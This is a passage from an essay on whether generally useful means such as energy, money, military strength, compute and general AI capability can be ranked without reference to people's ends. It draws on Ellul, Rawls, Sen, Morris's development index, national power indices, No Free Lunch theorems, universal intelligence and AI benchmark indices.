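Restraint is central to Ellul's later ethics. Rognon (2024), in *Theology of Technique*, explains Ellul's three terms. Power is the capacity to do something, powerlessness is the lack of that capacity, and non-power is choosing not to use a capacity one has. Ellul's model was Jesus, who in the Gospels declines to call down legions of angels when soldiers arrest him and refuses to come down from the cross. Ellul extended non-power even to defending one's own life, so on this view survival doesn't justify using every means one has. Rognon also gives milder examples: driving more slowly than one could, refusing to compete at work, teaching children to cooperate, and leaving a technical innovation alone while its effects are uncertain.

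A defender of generally useful means might argue that they serve even the end of non-power, because the more people are able to do, the more they can refrain from doing. Someone without a car can't show restraint by driving slowly, so perhaps even Ellul's Christian should want more options. This argument works if the power comes as a gift. But someone who spends ten years earning the money for a faster car, in order to drive it slowly, has spent those years on the pursuit of power that Ellul wanted people to refuse. The billionaire's career wasn't worthwhile for Gallow because it took too much time, but for someone committed to non-power, pursuing power would be wrong even if it took no time.

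The defender could also treat restraint as a method and measure its results. Ellul rejects this in a passage that Rognon quotes from *Theology and Technique* (drafted in the 1970s and published in English in 2024). He thinks that people who defend non-violence by citing Gandhi to show that it succeeds turn it into one technique among others, which they will use if it brings the result they want and abandon for violence if it doesn't. He prefers to admit that non-power is inefficient and say that it is still good and just.

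He didn't always keep to this. Rognon also quotes him as writing that only non-power now "has a chance to save the world", which sounds like a recommendation based on results. If results are the reason for choosing non-power, a follower should abandon it on finding something more likely to save the world. If non-power is an end in itself, it is a clear exception to the rule that more powerful methods are better for everyone. Such exceptions may not be very rare, since parents who let a small child win at cards don't want help playing better.

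### Rawls and the goods that everyone wants

Political philosophers had a similar dispute in the 1970s about how to compare the shares that people with different ends receive. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents, social position or ends. They judge which arrangements would serve them better by using a list of *primary goods*, which a rational person wants whatever else they want: rights and liberties, powers and opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. Sharadin lists primary goods among several earlier uses of the idea that Bostrom applied to machines.

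Rawls allowed for people like the monk, who may not want more of these goods, for religious or other reasons, once they learn what their ends are. But nobody will force them to accept more, so it is still rational to ask for a larger share from behind the veil of ignorance.

Adina Schwartz objected to this in *Moral Neutrality and Primary Goods* (1973). She described a socialist who believes that people realise themselves through their work and their community, and that wealth beyond a modest amount gets in the way. Turning down their own share won't help such a person if they object to living in a society that chases wealth. Thomas Nagel argued more generally in *Rawls on Justice* (1973) that primary goods advance many plans of life, but not equally well, and that they are less useful to people who think a good life requires a particular kind of society. He concluded that Rawls had assumed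 an individualistic view in which the best thing for people is to follow their own path without interference.

Money can buy a sailing boat, but it can't easily buy a village where everybody keeps the Sabbath. Doubling everyone's income might help the sailor a good deal while making the village harder to hold together, because the neighbours could now afford to drive elsewhere on Saturdays. A believer who refuses the extra money can't stop the neighbours from accepting it.

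Rawls first replied, in *Fairness to Goodness* (1975), that primary goods serve shared ends as well as private ones, and that people in a just society can form religious and other communities. He later redefined primary goods as what people need *as free and equal citizens*, which made the list depend on a moral conception of the person as well as on facts about psychology. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he also accepted that no society can make room for every way of life. He thought fair institutions could be neutral in their aims but not in their effects.

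These seem good answers for a theory of justice, which can start from a moral view about citizens. Ellul's defender can't use them, because the purpose of counting money or energy was to avoid starting from a view about what people should be able to do.

Amartya Sen raised a different difficulty in his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?*. People differ in what they can do with the same goods, so someone with a disability may need more income than others to live equally well. Sen accused Rawls of a kind of fetishism about goods, and proposed looking instead at people's *capabilities*, what they are able to do and be. The problem remains even when everyone has the same end. Two neighbours may both want only to visit friends across town, but one can take the bus for €2 a trip, while the other uses a wheelchair that doesn't fit on the bus and has to take a taxi for €20.

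| Arrangement | Money for each neighbour | Trips by the bus passenger | Trips by the wheelchair user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old buses | €600 | 300 | 30 |
| Buses with ramps | €500 | 250 | 250 |

The old buses are better for both neighbours in terms of money but far worse for one of them in terms of trips. This difference doesn't depend on any disagreement about ends.

Rawls replied that his theory began with people whose capacities fall within a normal range, and that legislators could deal with illness and disability later, when they knew how common these were and what treatment cost. He also argued that primary goods already take account of basic capabilities, because they are what citizens need to act as citizens. Sen didn't accept that the problem was confined to special cases, since age, pregnancy, climate and much else affect what everyone can do with an income. His own approach is hard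 to reduce to a single scale, however, because people have many capabilities, and ranking one set of them above another usually requires a judgement about which matter more.

### When the means becomes the end

Sen and Rawls could both treat people's ends as given. The German sociologist Georg Simmel thought that money changes them. In *The Philosophy of Money* (1900), he described money as the purest example of a means, because it has no purpose of its own. He argued that a sum of money is worth more than any one thing it can buy, as its owner also has the choice among all the others. This is close to the argument from generally useful means. But Simmel thought that the same generality helps to turn money into an end. People have to give so much attention to getting it that they lose sight of what they wanted it for. In the extreme case, misers enjoy the power to buy things and would lose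 that power by buying any. (They have a capacity and choose not to use it, so they almost fit Ellul's definition of non-power, though he would have been appalled.)

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner described a similar process in organisations, which he called "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. They first judge their tools by efficiency, speed and precise measurement, then come to value these qualities for their own sake, even where they make little sense. Large organisations may also look for new missions to suit their equipment, or promote the needs their products serve. For example, a hospital might buy an expensive scanner to diagnose certain patients and later set its doctors a target for keeping it busy.

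Ellul was even more pessimistic. In a 1983 essay, excerpted in *Jacques Ellul on Technique As An Obstacle To Ethics*, he argues that technical means follow their own laws and no longer serve the ends people set for them. He doubts that humanity can simply decide to impose better ends, because upbringing, work and entertainment have already adapted people to technique.

Suppose everyone in a town comes to want money for its own sake, and nothing else. They will all rank methods by how much money each yields, and a visitor who surveyed them would find perfect agreement. This ranking depends on one end that everybody happens to share, though the visitor might mistake it for an ends-independent measure. If a single person who wanted quiet moved in, the town would no longer agree.

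Reverse adaptation also causes trouble for a defender who relies only on the ends that people actually have. If a town builds roads for cars and its shops move to the outskirts, nearly everyone may want to drive two generations later. The roads would then be an improvement by the residents' present preferences, but their grandparents might have disagreed. If the town had built tramlines instead, the residents might now be just as sure that trams were an improvement. The defender could count a method as better only if both generations' preferences favor it, but that is dominance again, and it would leave many pairs of methods unranked.

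## Combining energy, money and military strength into one measure

In the town where everyone wanted only money, a visitor could rank methods by a single number. But most methods yield several generally useful things at once, in different mixtures. Even if each of these things helps with any end, we can't rank the mixtures without the third step of the reply, which puts different means on one scale.

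### The exchange rate between two means

Suppose method B yields 120 units of energy and 12 units of compute, the computing power used to train or run AI systems. Method C yields 90 units of energy and 20 of compute. Neither dominates the other. To add up each method's yield, we need a weight $w$, the number of units of energy that one unit of compute counts for. B then ranks higher if

$$120 + 12w > 90 + 20w, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad w < 3.75$$

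With a weight of 2, B wins by 144 to 130. With a weight of 5, C wins by 190 to 180.

A person's ends could supply the weight, but different people would set it differently. A firm that trains AI systems might set it at 10, and a grower with greenhouses to heat might set it near zero. A defender of the reply therefore needs another source for the weight, and the best candidate is the market. If anyone can trade a unit of compute for 5 units of energy, the owner of C can sell 8 units of compute and end up with 130 units of energy and 12 of compute. That is more energy than B yields and just as much compute, so C is better even for the grower. If a unit of compute trades for 2 units of energy instead, the owner of B can buy 8 units of compute for 16 of energy and end up with 104 units of energy and 20 of compute, which is better than what C yields.

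This is a success for the defender, because the ranking no longer depends on what the chooser wants, though it still depends on other people's demand, which sets the price. It also requires trade without losses. Suppose buying a unit of compute takes 5 units of energy, but selling one brings in only 3. The owner of C can now get only 114 units of energy while keeping 12 of compute, and the owner of B can get only 18 units of compute while keeping 90 of energy. Neither owner can match what the other has, so neither technology ranks above the other. A government choosing for a whole country has the further problem that selling that much compute would lower the price.

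Engineering can sometimes convert one resource into another, as trade does. If a data centre with idle machines can turn 3 units of energy into one of compute, B's owner can reach 90 units of energy and 22 of compute, which is better than C for every end. If each unit of compute takes 4 units of energy, B's owner can keep 90 units of energy but gets only 19.5 of compute, too few to match C. C's owner can't run the machines backwards to recover energy, so neither technology ranks above the other.

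Failing that, an index-maker can pick a rule, such as scoring each yield as a percentage of the highest on offer and adding the percentages. The ranking of two methods can then depend on which others are on offer, even though the rule looks neutral. If B scores 100 for energy and 60 for compute, and C scores 75 and 100, C leads by 175 to 160. If a third method is then added that yields 60 units of compute and no energy, the compute scores of B and C drop to 20 and 33, and B leads C by 120 to 108. B and C yield the same as before, and the third method comes last, but its addition has cut the weight of a unit of compute, relative to a unit of energy, from 6 to 2. Indices that average an AI system's scores on different tests also need weights.

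### Leslie White and energy

One way to avoid weights is to count a single means that all the others depend on. The American anthropologist Leslie White proposed energy. In *The Evolution of Culture* (1959) and earlier essays, he held that culture develops as people harness more energy per head, or as their tools use it more efficiently. Energy use per person has grown greatly. Wolpert and Harper (2025), citing more recent estimates, put it at a small multiple of 2,000 kilocalories a day for the first humans and between 10,000 and 100,000 today.

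White needed the clause about efficiency. A draughty house may burn twice as much gas as an insulated one to keep its owner equally warm, but nobody would call it more advanced. Efficiency again depends on what one counts as the result, and White counted goods and services that serve human needs. Leaving out the result would mean measuring only how much energy is used.

### How Ian Morris scores civilisations

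Ian Morris, a historian and archaeologist at Stanford, made the most thorough recent attempt to measure a society's general ability. *Developing Scales of Development* (Currie 2014) finds White's approach the closest precedent for it. Morris wanted to explain why Western countries came to dominate the world, and thought historians couldn't agree because they had never measured what they were explaining. *Social Development* (Morris 2010), an electronic companion to his book *Why the West Rules—For Now*, defines social development as a group's ability to master its physical and intellectual environment and get things done.

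He compares two lines of societies from 14,000 BCE to 2000 CE. The "West" descends from the first farmers of south-west Asia and the "East" from those between the Yellow and Yangzi rivers. He scores only each line's most developed core at each date, so the West's core moves from Mesopotamia and Egypt through Rome to north-west Europe and then to the United States.

The index has four parts:

- energy capture, in kilocalories per person per day, including food, fuel and animal feed;
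- organisation, for which the population of the largest city stands in;
- war-making capacity, which Morris estimates from the size, weapons and effectiveness of armies;
- information technology, which combines literacy with the means of storing and sending information.

Each part of Morris's index is worth up to 250 points, and the region with the higher figure in 2000 CE sets the maximum. Americans used about 230,000 kilocalories of energy per person per day, so one point stands for 920. The largest city, Tokyo, had just over 26 million people, so one point for organisation stands for a little over 100,000. An extra 920 kilocalories a day for everyone therefore counts for as much as about 100,000 more people in the largest city. This exchange rate follows from American energy use and the size of Tokyo in 2000, not from a judgement that anyone would accept the trade.

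The West leads on this index until around the middle of the first millennium CE. The East then leads until the late eighteenth century, when the West overtakes it. The scores for Rome in the first century and Song China in the eleventh both stop rising a little above 40 points, a level that neither region permanently exceeds until the industrial revolution.

### Equal weights that aren't equal

The four parts of the measure have the same maximum score, but as Currie points out, energy generally supplies three-quarters or more of the total. Early societies score reasonably well on energy even compared with modern America, because people have always needed food and fuel, but they score almost nothing on war-making compared with a nuclear arsenal. Around 1770, neither East nor West earns a full point for war or for information.

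The historian Kenneth Pomeranz, whom Morris counts among the leading defenders of a late and partly accidental Western rise, compares the weight the index gives to energy and to military strength. In 1800 the West captured about 6 per cent more energy per head than the East, which gives it a lead of roughly 2 points. Pomeranz (2011), in *How Big Should Historians Think?*, notes that this is more than four times what the West gains for all its military progress between 3000 BCE, before chariots and iron weapons, and the age of Napoleon. He concludes that for most of history the index mainly measures how much energy a society captured.

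Small differences in energy use are a poor guide to differences in what people can do. Pomeranz accepts that the 43-fold gap between the United States and Bangladesh reflects a real difference in ability. But Canadians use about twice as much energy as the Japanese, and North Koreans nearly twice as much as Filipinos, and some of this is due to climate, heavy industry and diet. A dinner of beef stew and ice cream, for example, takes far more energy than one of stir-fried chicken and berries.

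Morris can answer that the weights hardly affect his conclusions, and he has good evidence. With energy alone, the East still leads from about 550 to 1750. Currie reports that taking logarithms of the scores before adding them, which reduces the dominance of energy, leaves basically the same pattern. So does moving the scores up or down by 10 per cent. Currie also tried using only the populations of the largest cities, which he considers the most objective of the data, and again found an early Western lead followed by a long Chinese one. (He has more doubts about the military scores, because Morris set them partly by comparing East and West directly, which partly builds the answer into the data.) Morris says the results agree because the traits overlap heavily through most of history. Societies with more energy tended to have bigger cities and stronger armies, so almost any set of weights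 gives the same order.

This is probably right for the broad pattern, though not for every date. In 1800 the West led on energy but China still had the largest city, so giving enough weight to cities would place the Western recovery later than Morris does. In 2000 the largest city was Tokyo, so the East would be ahead on cities alone.

The overlap has also weakened. Morris estimates that during the twentieth century energy capture per person doubled, while the largest city grew fourfold, war-making capacity fiftyfold and information technology eightyfold. As a measure of how much more the leading society could do in 2000 than in 1900, the plain average of these multiples is 34 and the geometric mean is about 13. Morris is right to treat the divergence as a reason not to rely on energy alone, but it also makes the weights matter more now than they did in ancient Egypt. A society choosing between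 B and C faces the same difficulty, because the two methods differ in their mixture.

### Getting which things done?

Pomeranz also objects that "getting things done" isn't a single ability. Song China was rich and could administer a huge population, yet its wealth didn't reliably bring it success against the nomads of the steppe. Frederick the Great's Prussia would have destroyed a Roman legion, but its people weren't necessarily better off than Romans. Societies also reshape their surroundings for purposes as different as keeping warm, displaying rank and pleasing gods. Pomeranz thinks Morris has measured power rather than development. He considers an index of power worth having, and easier to construct because it is relatively clear who has won a war. He would, however, make separate indices for shorter periods.

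Morris had anticipated some of this. He insists that his scores don't measure moral worth or happiness, and that modern Japan can be more developed than medieval Japan without its people being luckier. He tells anyone who thinks he has measured the wrong thing to find something that better explains why the West rules. He also distinguishes his index, which he designed to answer that one question, from earlier anthropologists' general-purpose scales of cultural complexity.

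That seems a reasonable defence for a historian, but it doesn't help a follower of Ellul, because Morris's question determined what went into the index. His formal definition lists what development is for: feeding, clothing and housing people, having children, explaining the world, settling disputes, extending power over other communities and resisting theirs. These are all ends, although they are common ones and some are also means to others. Military strength accounts for a quarter of the possible points because Morris was asking about domination. Someone asking which societies had best enabled their members to live as they wished would have to give those points to something else, and would run into Sen's problem that people differ in what they can do with the same goods.

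### Indices of national power

Unlike Morris, students of international politics only want to compare states that exist at the same time, and most of them think of power as something states use on one another. Their standard measure is the Composite Index of National Capability, which J. David Singer and colleagues developed for the Correlates of War project, a long-running effort to collect data on war. The index averages a state's share of the world total across six components: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. A state with 12 per cent of the world's iron and steel production and 6 per cent of each other component scores 7 per cent.

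Giving equal weight to shares of world totals again implies an exchange rate. If the world has 20 million soldiers and makes 1.6 billion tonnes of steel a year, a soldier counts for as much as 80 tonnes of steel. If world steel production doubles, a soldier will count for as much as 160 tonnes, even if soldiers have become no more useful. On this index, China passed the United States in the 1990s, when few people would have called China the stronger country.

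Michael Beckley argued in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that such indices measure gross resources and ignore what a country has to spend on feeding, policing and protecting its own people. Nineteenth-century China had a much larger economy than Britain but lost the Opium Wars, partly because it used most of what it produced to keep its population alive. Beckley makes a rough measure of what is left over by multiplying a country's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what it produces in a year, by its GDP per person.

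$$\text{GDP} \times \frac{\text{GDP}}{\text{population}} = \frac{\text{GDP}^2}{\text{population}}$$

Suppose one country produces 1,000 units with 1,000 people and another produces 500 units with 50 people. The first has twice the output, but by Beckley's measure the second has five times the power, 5,000 to 1,000.

The two measures give population weights of opposite sign. If a country's population grows while its output stays the same, its score rises on the Composite Index and falls on Beckley's. Both can be sensible, since more people can mean more recruits but they also have to eat. But counting their food against the score makes sense only for a government that wants resources for use against other states, and a government that wants its people well fed would have little reason to do so.

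An older formula included ends more openly. Ray Cline, a former senior CIA official, added up population and territory, economic capability and military capability, then multiplied the total by the sum of two further scores, for strategic purpose and national will. In the 1970s this gave the United States 35 units of power and the Soviet Union 67.5. Cline gave high strategy scores to countries with clear plans for expansion, with 0.8 for the Soviet Union and 0.3 for the United States. Under this formula, a country that abandoned a plan of conquest would lose power even if its military stayed the same.

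### Whether power can be spent like money

In *Power Analysis and World Politics*, the political scientist David Baldwin (1979) uses Cline's formula as an example of what not to do. He takes power to mean getting somebody to do what they otherwise wouldn't, so a statement about power is incomplete until it specifies who is influencing whom, and in what matter. The same is true of statements about resources. Bombers with nuclear weapons may help a state deter a nuclear attack but not help it recover a captured ship at short notice. Similarly, an architect can't say whether there is enough material without knowing whether the client wants a birdhouse or a cathedral.

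Baldwin criticized a common explanation for surprises like the American defeat in Vietnam, that the United States had the power but lacked the skill or the will to use it. He objected that this excuse is always available, so no outcome could show that an analyst had misjudged who was strong. He thought it more likely that the analysts had counted resources suited to a different contest, like a player counting on a good bridge hand in a game of poker.

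Guzzini (2010), in *Power analysis*, explains that a single index of power depends on *fungibility*, the ease with which a resource useful for one purpose can be turned to another. We can add up unlike resources only if some amount of one can replace some amount of another. Money is the model of a fungible resource. The owner of an oilfield can sell it and buy a factory, and a person who owes money to a chemist, a farmer and a bank can pay all three from the same account. Baldwin saw nothing comparable in politics, since a government that can deter a nuclear attack can't exchange this ability for the leadership of the developing world. Guzzini credits the French sociologist Raymond Aron with an earlier version of the point, that economists can put people's different aims on one scale because real economies already use money to do so, while diplomacy has no such currency.

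Baldwin accepted that some resources are more fungible than others. He expected money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats to rank high in fungibility, and hula hoops to rank low. But he recommended assuming that a resource works only in its own setting until someone shows otherwise.

Baldwin also argued that a resource that helps in one setting can do harm in another. Possessing nuclear weapons makes it harder for a country to get one of its citizens elected Secretary-General of the United Nations. Stockpiling food against a seven-year famine may weaken a government's case for refusing food aid to poorer countries. In the arithmetic of B and C, the resource's weight in such cases is negative rather than just uncertain, and an agent that can't hide or give up the resource would be better off with less of it. He called the lack of a common political currency "a real-world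 constraint to be lived with", rather than a flaw in method that better statistics might fix.

### Art's defence of force

In *American Foreign Policy and the Fungibility of Force* (1996), Robert Art agreed that force is less fungible than wealth but argued that it has effects well beyond the battlefield, in two ways. One is spillover, in which military strength changes the conditions under which states deal with one another on other matters. American protection during the Cold War made it easier for West European countries and Japan to open their markets, because they worried less about one another's growing strength. The other is linkage, in which a government makes a military favour conditional on a concession in another area, such as trade.

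Art seems right that force affects many non-military matters. This supports the first two steps of the reply, since a means can serve many ends indirectly. But it isn't enough to establish a common scale, because how much a favour is worth depends on who receives it. An ally afraid of its neighbour may make large trade concessions to keep foreign troops on its soil, while an ally that feels safe may offer nothing, or pay to see them leave.

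Guzzini reports that Art also argues it would be absurd to deny that leaders sometimes form a rough idea of each other's capabilities. Guzzini accepts this but thinks it addresses a different question. If diplomats compare navies by the number of warships, that number works as a measure because they have agreed to use it. A rival can dispute this convention in a way that it can't dispute a market price.

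### When winning is the only thing that counts

Baldwin's approach allows a single scale when an analyst studies one kind of outcome. He says that much theorising about the balance of power tacitly assumes that power means the capacity to win wars, and he wants theorists to state this assumption. Once they do, it is more plausible to treat steel, soldiers and money as interchangeable, because all three contribute to the same result. Theorists can then also check the weight they give each resource against history.

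Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel, in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (2019), examined militarised disputes, which range from threats and shows of force to wars. They found that the usual ratio of two states' Composite Index scores predicts the outcome barely better than guessing. Beckley tested his own measure on wars and disputes of the past two centuries. It predicted the winner more often than either GDP or the Composite Index did, though he doesn't suggest that a product of two economic figures accounts for everything that wins wars.

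Carroll and Kenkel then used machine learning to find the best way of combining the data behind the Composite Index. Their new score predicted outcomes about ten times as well as the old ratio. The data therefore contained useful information about who prevails, but weighting the components equally had lost most of it. Machine learning could find a better formula only because Carroll and Kenkel had specified which outcomes to predict. A government that wanted one of its citizens elected Secretary-General would need a different formula, in which nuclear weapons might well lower its score.

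## Compute and general capability as measures of better AI

Carroll and Kenkel could weigh steel against soldiers because they had said which outcomes they wanted to predict. People who compare AI systems often call one more capable than another without saying what it is more capable of doing. Usually they mean *general capability*, an AI system's ability to perform well across many different tasks. Nobody would need to ask which tasks matter if one system dominated its rival across all of them, but when two good systems compete, each is normally better at some tasks.

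### When every problem counts equally

In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), David Wolpert and William Macready gave a mathematical reason to doubt that any method is better in general. They considered search procedures, which try one possible solution after another and use the results so far to choose what to try next. They showed that all such procedures do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, provided that none tries the same solution twice.

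An example with three boxes shows why. Each box is empty or holds a prize, so there are eight possible arrangements. Ann opens the boxes in order. Ben opens the first box, then the second if he found a prize or the third if he didn't. After two boxes, each of them has found at least one prize in six of the eight arrangements, even though Ben's plan seems cleverer. Of the four arrangements where the first box is empty, the second box holds a prize in two, and so does the third, so Ben gains nothing by skipping to the third.

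Suppose the first two boxes always match and the third is always the opposite. Only two arrangements remain, and Ben finds a prize in both, while Ann finds a prize in only one. Ben's plan is better for boxes with that pattern but would be worse for other patterns.

Learning from examples works in the same way. The network that learned to add four-digit numbers does no better on new sums than a network that guesses, when performance is averaged over all the functions that fit its examples. According to *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), people often take such theorems to show that no general-purpose algorithm exists and that researchers should concentrate on particular fields.

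The usual reply is that the average includes the wrong problems, because it counts every possible problem equally and nearly all of them are noise. A string of bits can be compressed only if it has some pattern, and fewer than one string in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits, because there are too few short descriptions. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) reports that real-world datasets, by contrast, are highly compressible, and that even networks designed for images can compress data from apparently unrelated fields.

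This reply helps the defender because whether a problem is noise is a fact about the world and doesn't depend on anybody's ends. But many patterned problems remain after we exclude the noise, and different methods suit different patterns.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a rule for how much each problem should count. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they took intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything that answers the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game or a job. The score of an agent π is

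$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

$V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected reward in environment $\mu$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that simulates the environment. Every extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. Legg and Hutter defended this weighting with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

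The formula has no separate term for ends because the rewards belong to the environment. Ordinary chess and a version where the aim is to lose all your pieces are two environments, each with its own weight. Weighting environments therefore also weights ends, and the ends that are shortest to program count most. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments need programs of more than 100 bits (about a dozen typed characters), yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those that need fewer.

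The length of a program also depends on the language. Legg and Hutter's measure needs a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program, and a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Suppose a maze takes 3 bits and an auction 6 bits on one machine, and the lengths are swapped on another. One agent earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the auction, and a second earns 0.4 and 0.8. If we count only these two environments, the first agent scores higher than the second on the first machine, 0.116 to 0.063, and lower on the second machine, 0.039 to 0.106.

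In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that there is no limit to such reversals under Hutter's own measure. For each reference machine, an idealised agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which AIXI's first action brings zero reward for ever and any other first action brings full reward for ever. They then change the reference machine so that this environment carries 99 per cent of the weight. The original AIXI now scores at most 0.01, and every agent that begins differently scores at least 0.99. They also show that any agent a real computer could run, even one that does nothing, comes close to the top score under some choice of reference machine.

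One could object that nobody would choose such a machine. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but they know of no successful definition of a natural one. If we require the machine to be easy to simulate on some standard computer, we still have to choose the standard computer.

Dropping the weights and relying on dominance doesn't help either. Leike and Hutter prove that, across all computable environments, no agent dominates any other. If two agents ever behave differently, there is an environment that treats them identically until their actions first differ, then rewards one choice forever and the other never. So dominance, which could rule out the old oil boiler, can't rule out any agent.

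### What real tasks have in common

People don't buy AI systems to use in worlds that punish a system's first move. A defender of general capability as a measure can therefore ask, without disputing the theorems, whether systems that are good at some of the tasks people actually set are also good at the rest.

Language models that do well on one benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks) tend to do well on others. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues compared the scores of about a hundred models on standard benchmarks in *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), and found that a single number per model accounted for roughly four-fifths of the variation. Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI did a similar analysis in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), and again the largest pattern was that some models did better at nearly everything. The next largest pattern distinguished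 models that were good at long tasks with tools but weaker at mathematics and at interpreting images. The title refers to Anthropic's Claude models, which fitted this description best.

Correlations like these depend on which models one compares. Each year developers have spent more on training and trained their models on more kinds of task. A model from 2026 therefore beats one from 2023 at almost everything, and this alone would make scores on unrelated tasks rise together. (Morris's scores for ancient societies hardly depended on his weights for a similar reason.) We can infer much less from the correlation about two leading models released in the same month.

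Epoch AI turned the common pattern into a scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it launched with nearly 40 underlying benchmarks. The statistical method, *item response theory*, comes from the design of examinations. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, which is how sharply scores on it rise with capability. The predicted score is

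$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the known scores. The table uses invented difficulties and a slope of 0.1.

| Model's capability | Benchmark of difficulty 120 | Benchmark of difficulty 160 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 95% | 27% |
| 160 | 98% | 50% |
| 170 | 99% | 73% |

The easier benchmark hardly separates these models while the harder one separates them well, so Epoch AI treats results on hard benchmarks as more informative about general capability. The method also lets Epoch AI compare models tested on different benchmarks, as long as each has results from at least four.

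The weights in this index come from the data, which seems to supply what the defender has been missing, but a task gets little weight if success on it has little to do with success elsewhere. If the slope of the harder benchmark were 0.01, the three models would score about 48, 50 and 52 per cent, and their results on it would barely affect their place on the scale. A task thus gets its influence by resembling other tasks on the list. An unusual task will barely count towards the index, even for somebody who cares only about that task, and Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field.

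People also have to choose which benchmarks to include. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, widely used, hard enough to leave room for improvement, and "economically valuable". The last criterion is a judgement about what people want done. If half the benchmarks tested comic verse, the common factor would probably be rather different.

The units need similar caution. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores can shift when new models or tests are added. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. If that still held, a 2-point lead would mean a time horizon about a third longer.

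Lee gives an example of such a lead in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164 on an index built only from software engineering benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra was the more capable model for someone who wanted the average task on Epoch's list done, but probably not for a programmer.

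### When the choice of tasks changes the verdict

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65 per cent in the October 2026 round. These results were fairly consistent with the two models' scores on the index.

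A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two successors. They were roughly level on the index, but on the tasks Fable 5.2 finished 17 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, which again averaged 65 per cent. None of the six models in this round met the standard for an employee on any task. Epoch AI is one small organisation with unusual work, so the gap might be smaller or reversed in a hospital or a bank. Still, the index would have been a poor guide for a manager at Epoch choosing between the two.

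GPT-6.2 Astra came first on another index, GDPx, despite doing badly at software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, biology, finance and quantitative trading. Kan and colleagues criticise other broad tests for choosing fields by their share of the economy. They left out government and real estate because they wanted to track the fields where the most advanced models will matter most. They say many tasks already don't justify the price of Fable 5.2.

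For many household tasks, it hardly matters which model ranks higher. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) recommends Fable 5.2 for long or difficult work but says that for "a thousand household uses" it isn't appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. The case is like Sharadin's stick of gum example, since both models can write a shopping list.

A general index may also mislead about *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run or modify. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that their developers tune models to benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do. Open-weight models may therefore be further behind the best closed ones than their scores suggest.

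A firm may still have good reason to choose the weaker model. If it downloads that model, it can retrain it on its own records and keep using it even if the developer raises prices. A firm that rents access to a stronger closed model can get harder tasks done, so each firm has options the other lacks.

The tasks missing from most indices may matter more than the weights on the tasks included. It is easy to check whether a proof is correct or a program passes its tests, but much harder to grade a research plan or advice to a family about where to live.

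Benchmarks favour tasks with results that are easy to check, because whoever runs one has to mark thousands of answers. Hong and colleagues list this among the reasons benchmark scores have risen faster than AI's economic impact, and add that developers sometimes train models to the test. Reinforcement learning also works best where a computer can check the answer. Developers can therefore improve their models most on the tasks that are easiest to include in an index, so a rising score may be weak evidence that the models give families better advice.

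### Predicting text

Some AI researchers would like to avoid lists of tasks and measure something more basic. Language models first go through *pretraining*, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from this stage. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and he proposes that developers compare their models by how well they predict. The measure is

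$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, in a text of $N$ tokens. $L$ is called the *loss* or *log-perplexity*, and perplexity itself is $e^L$. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 on text that left nothing to chance. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

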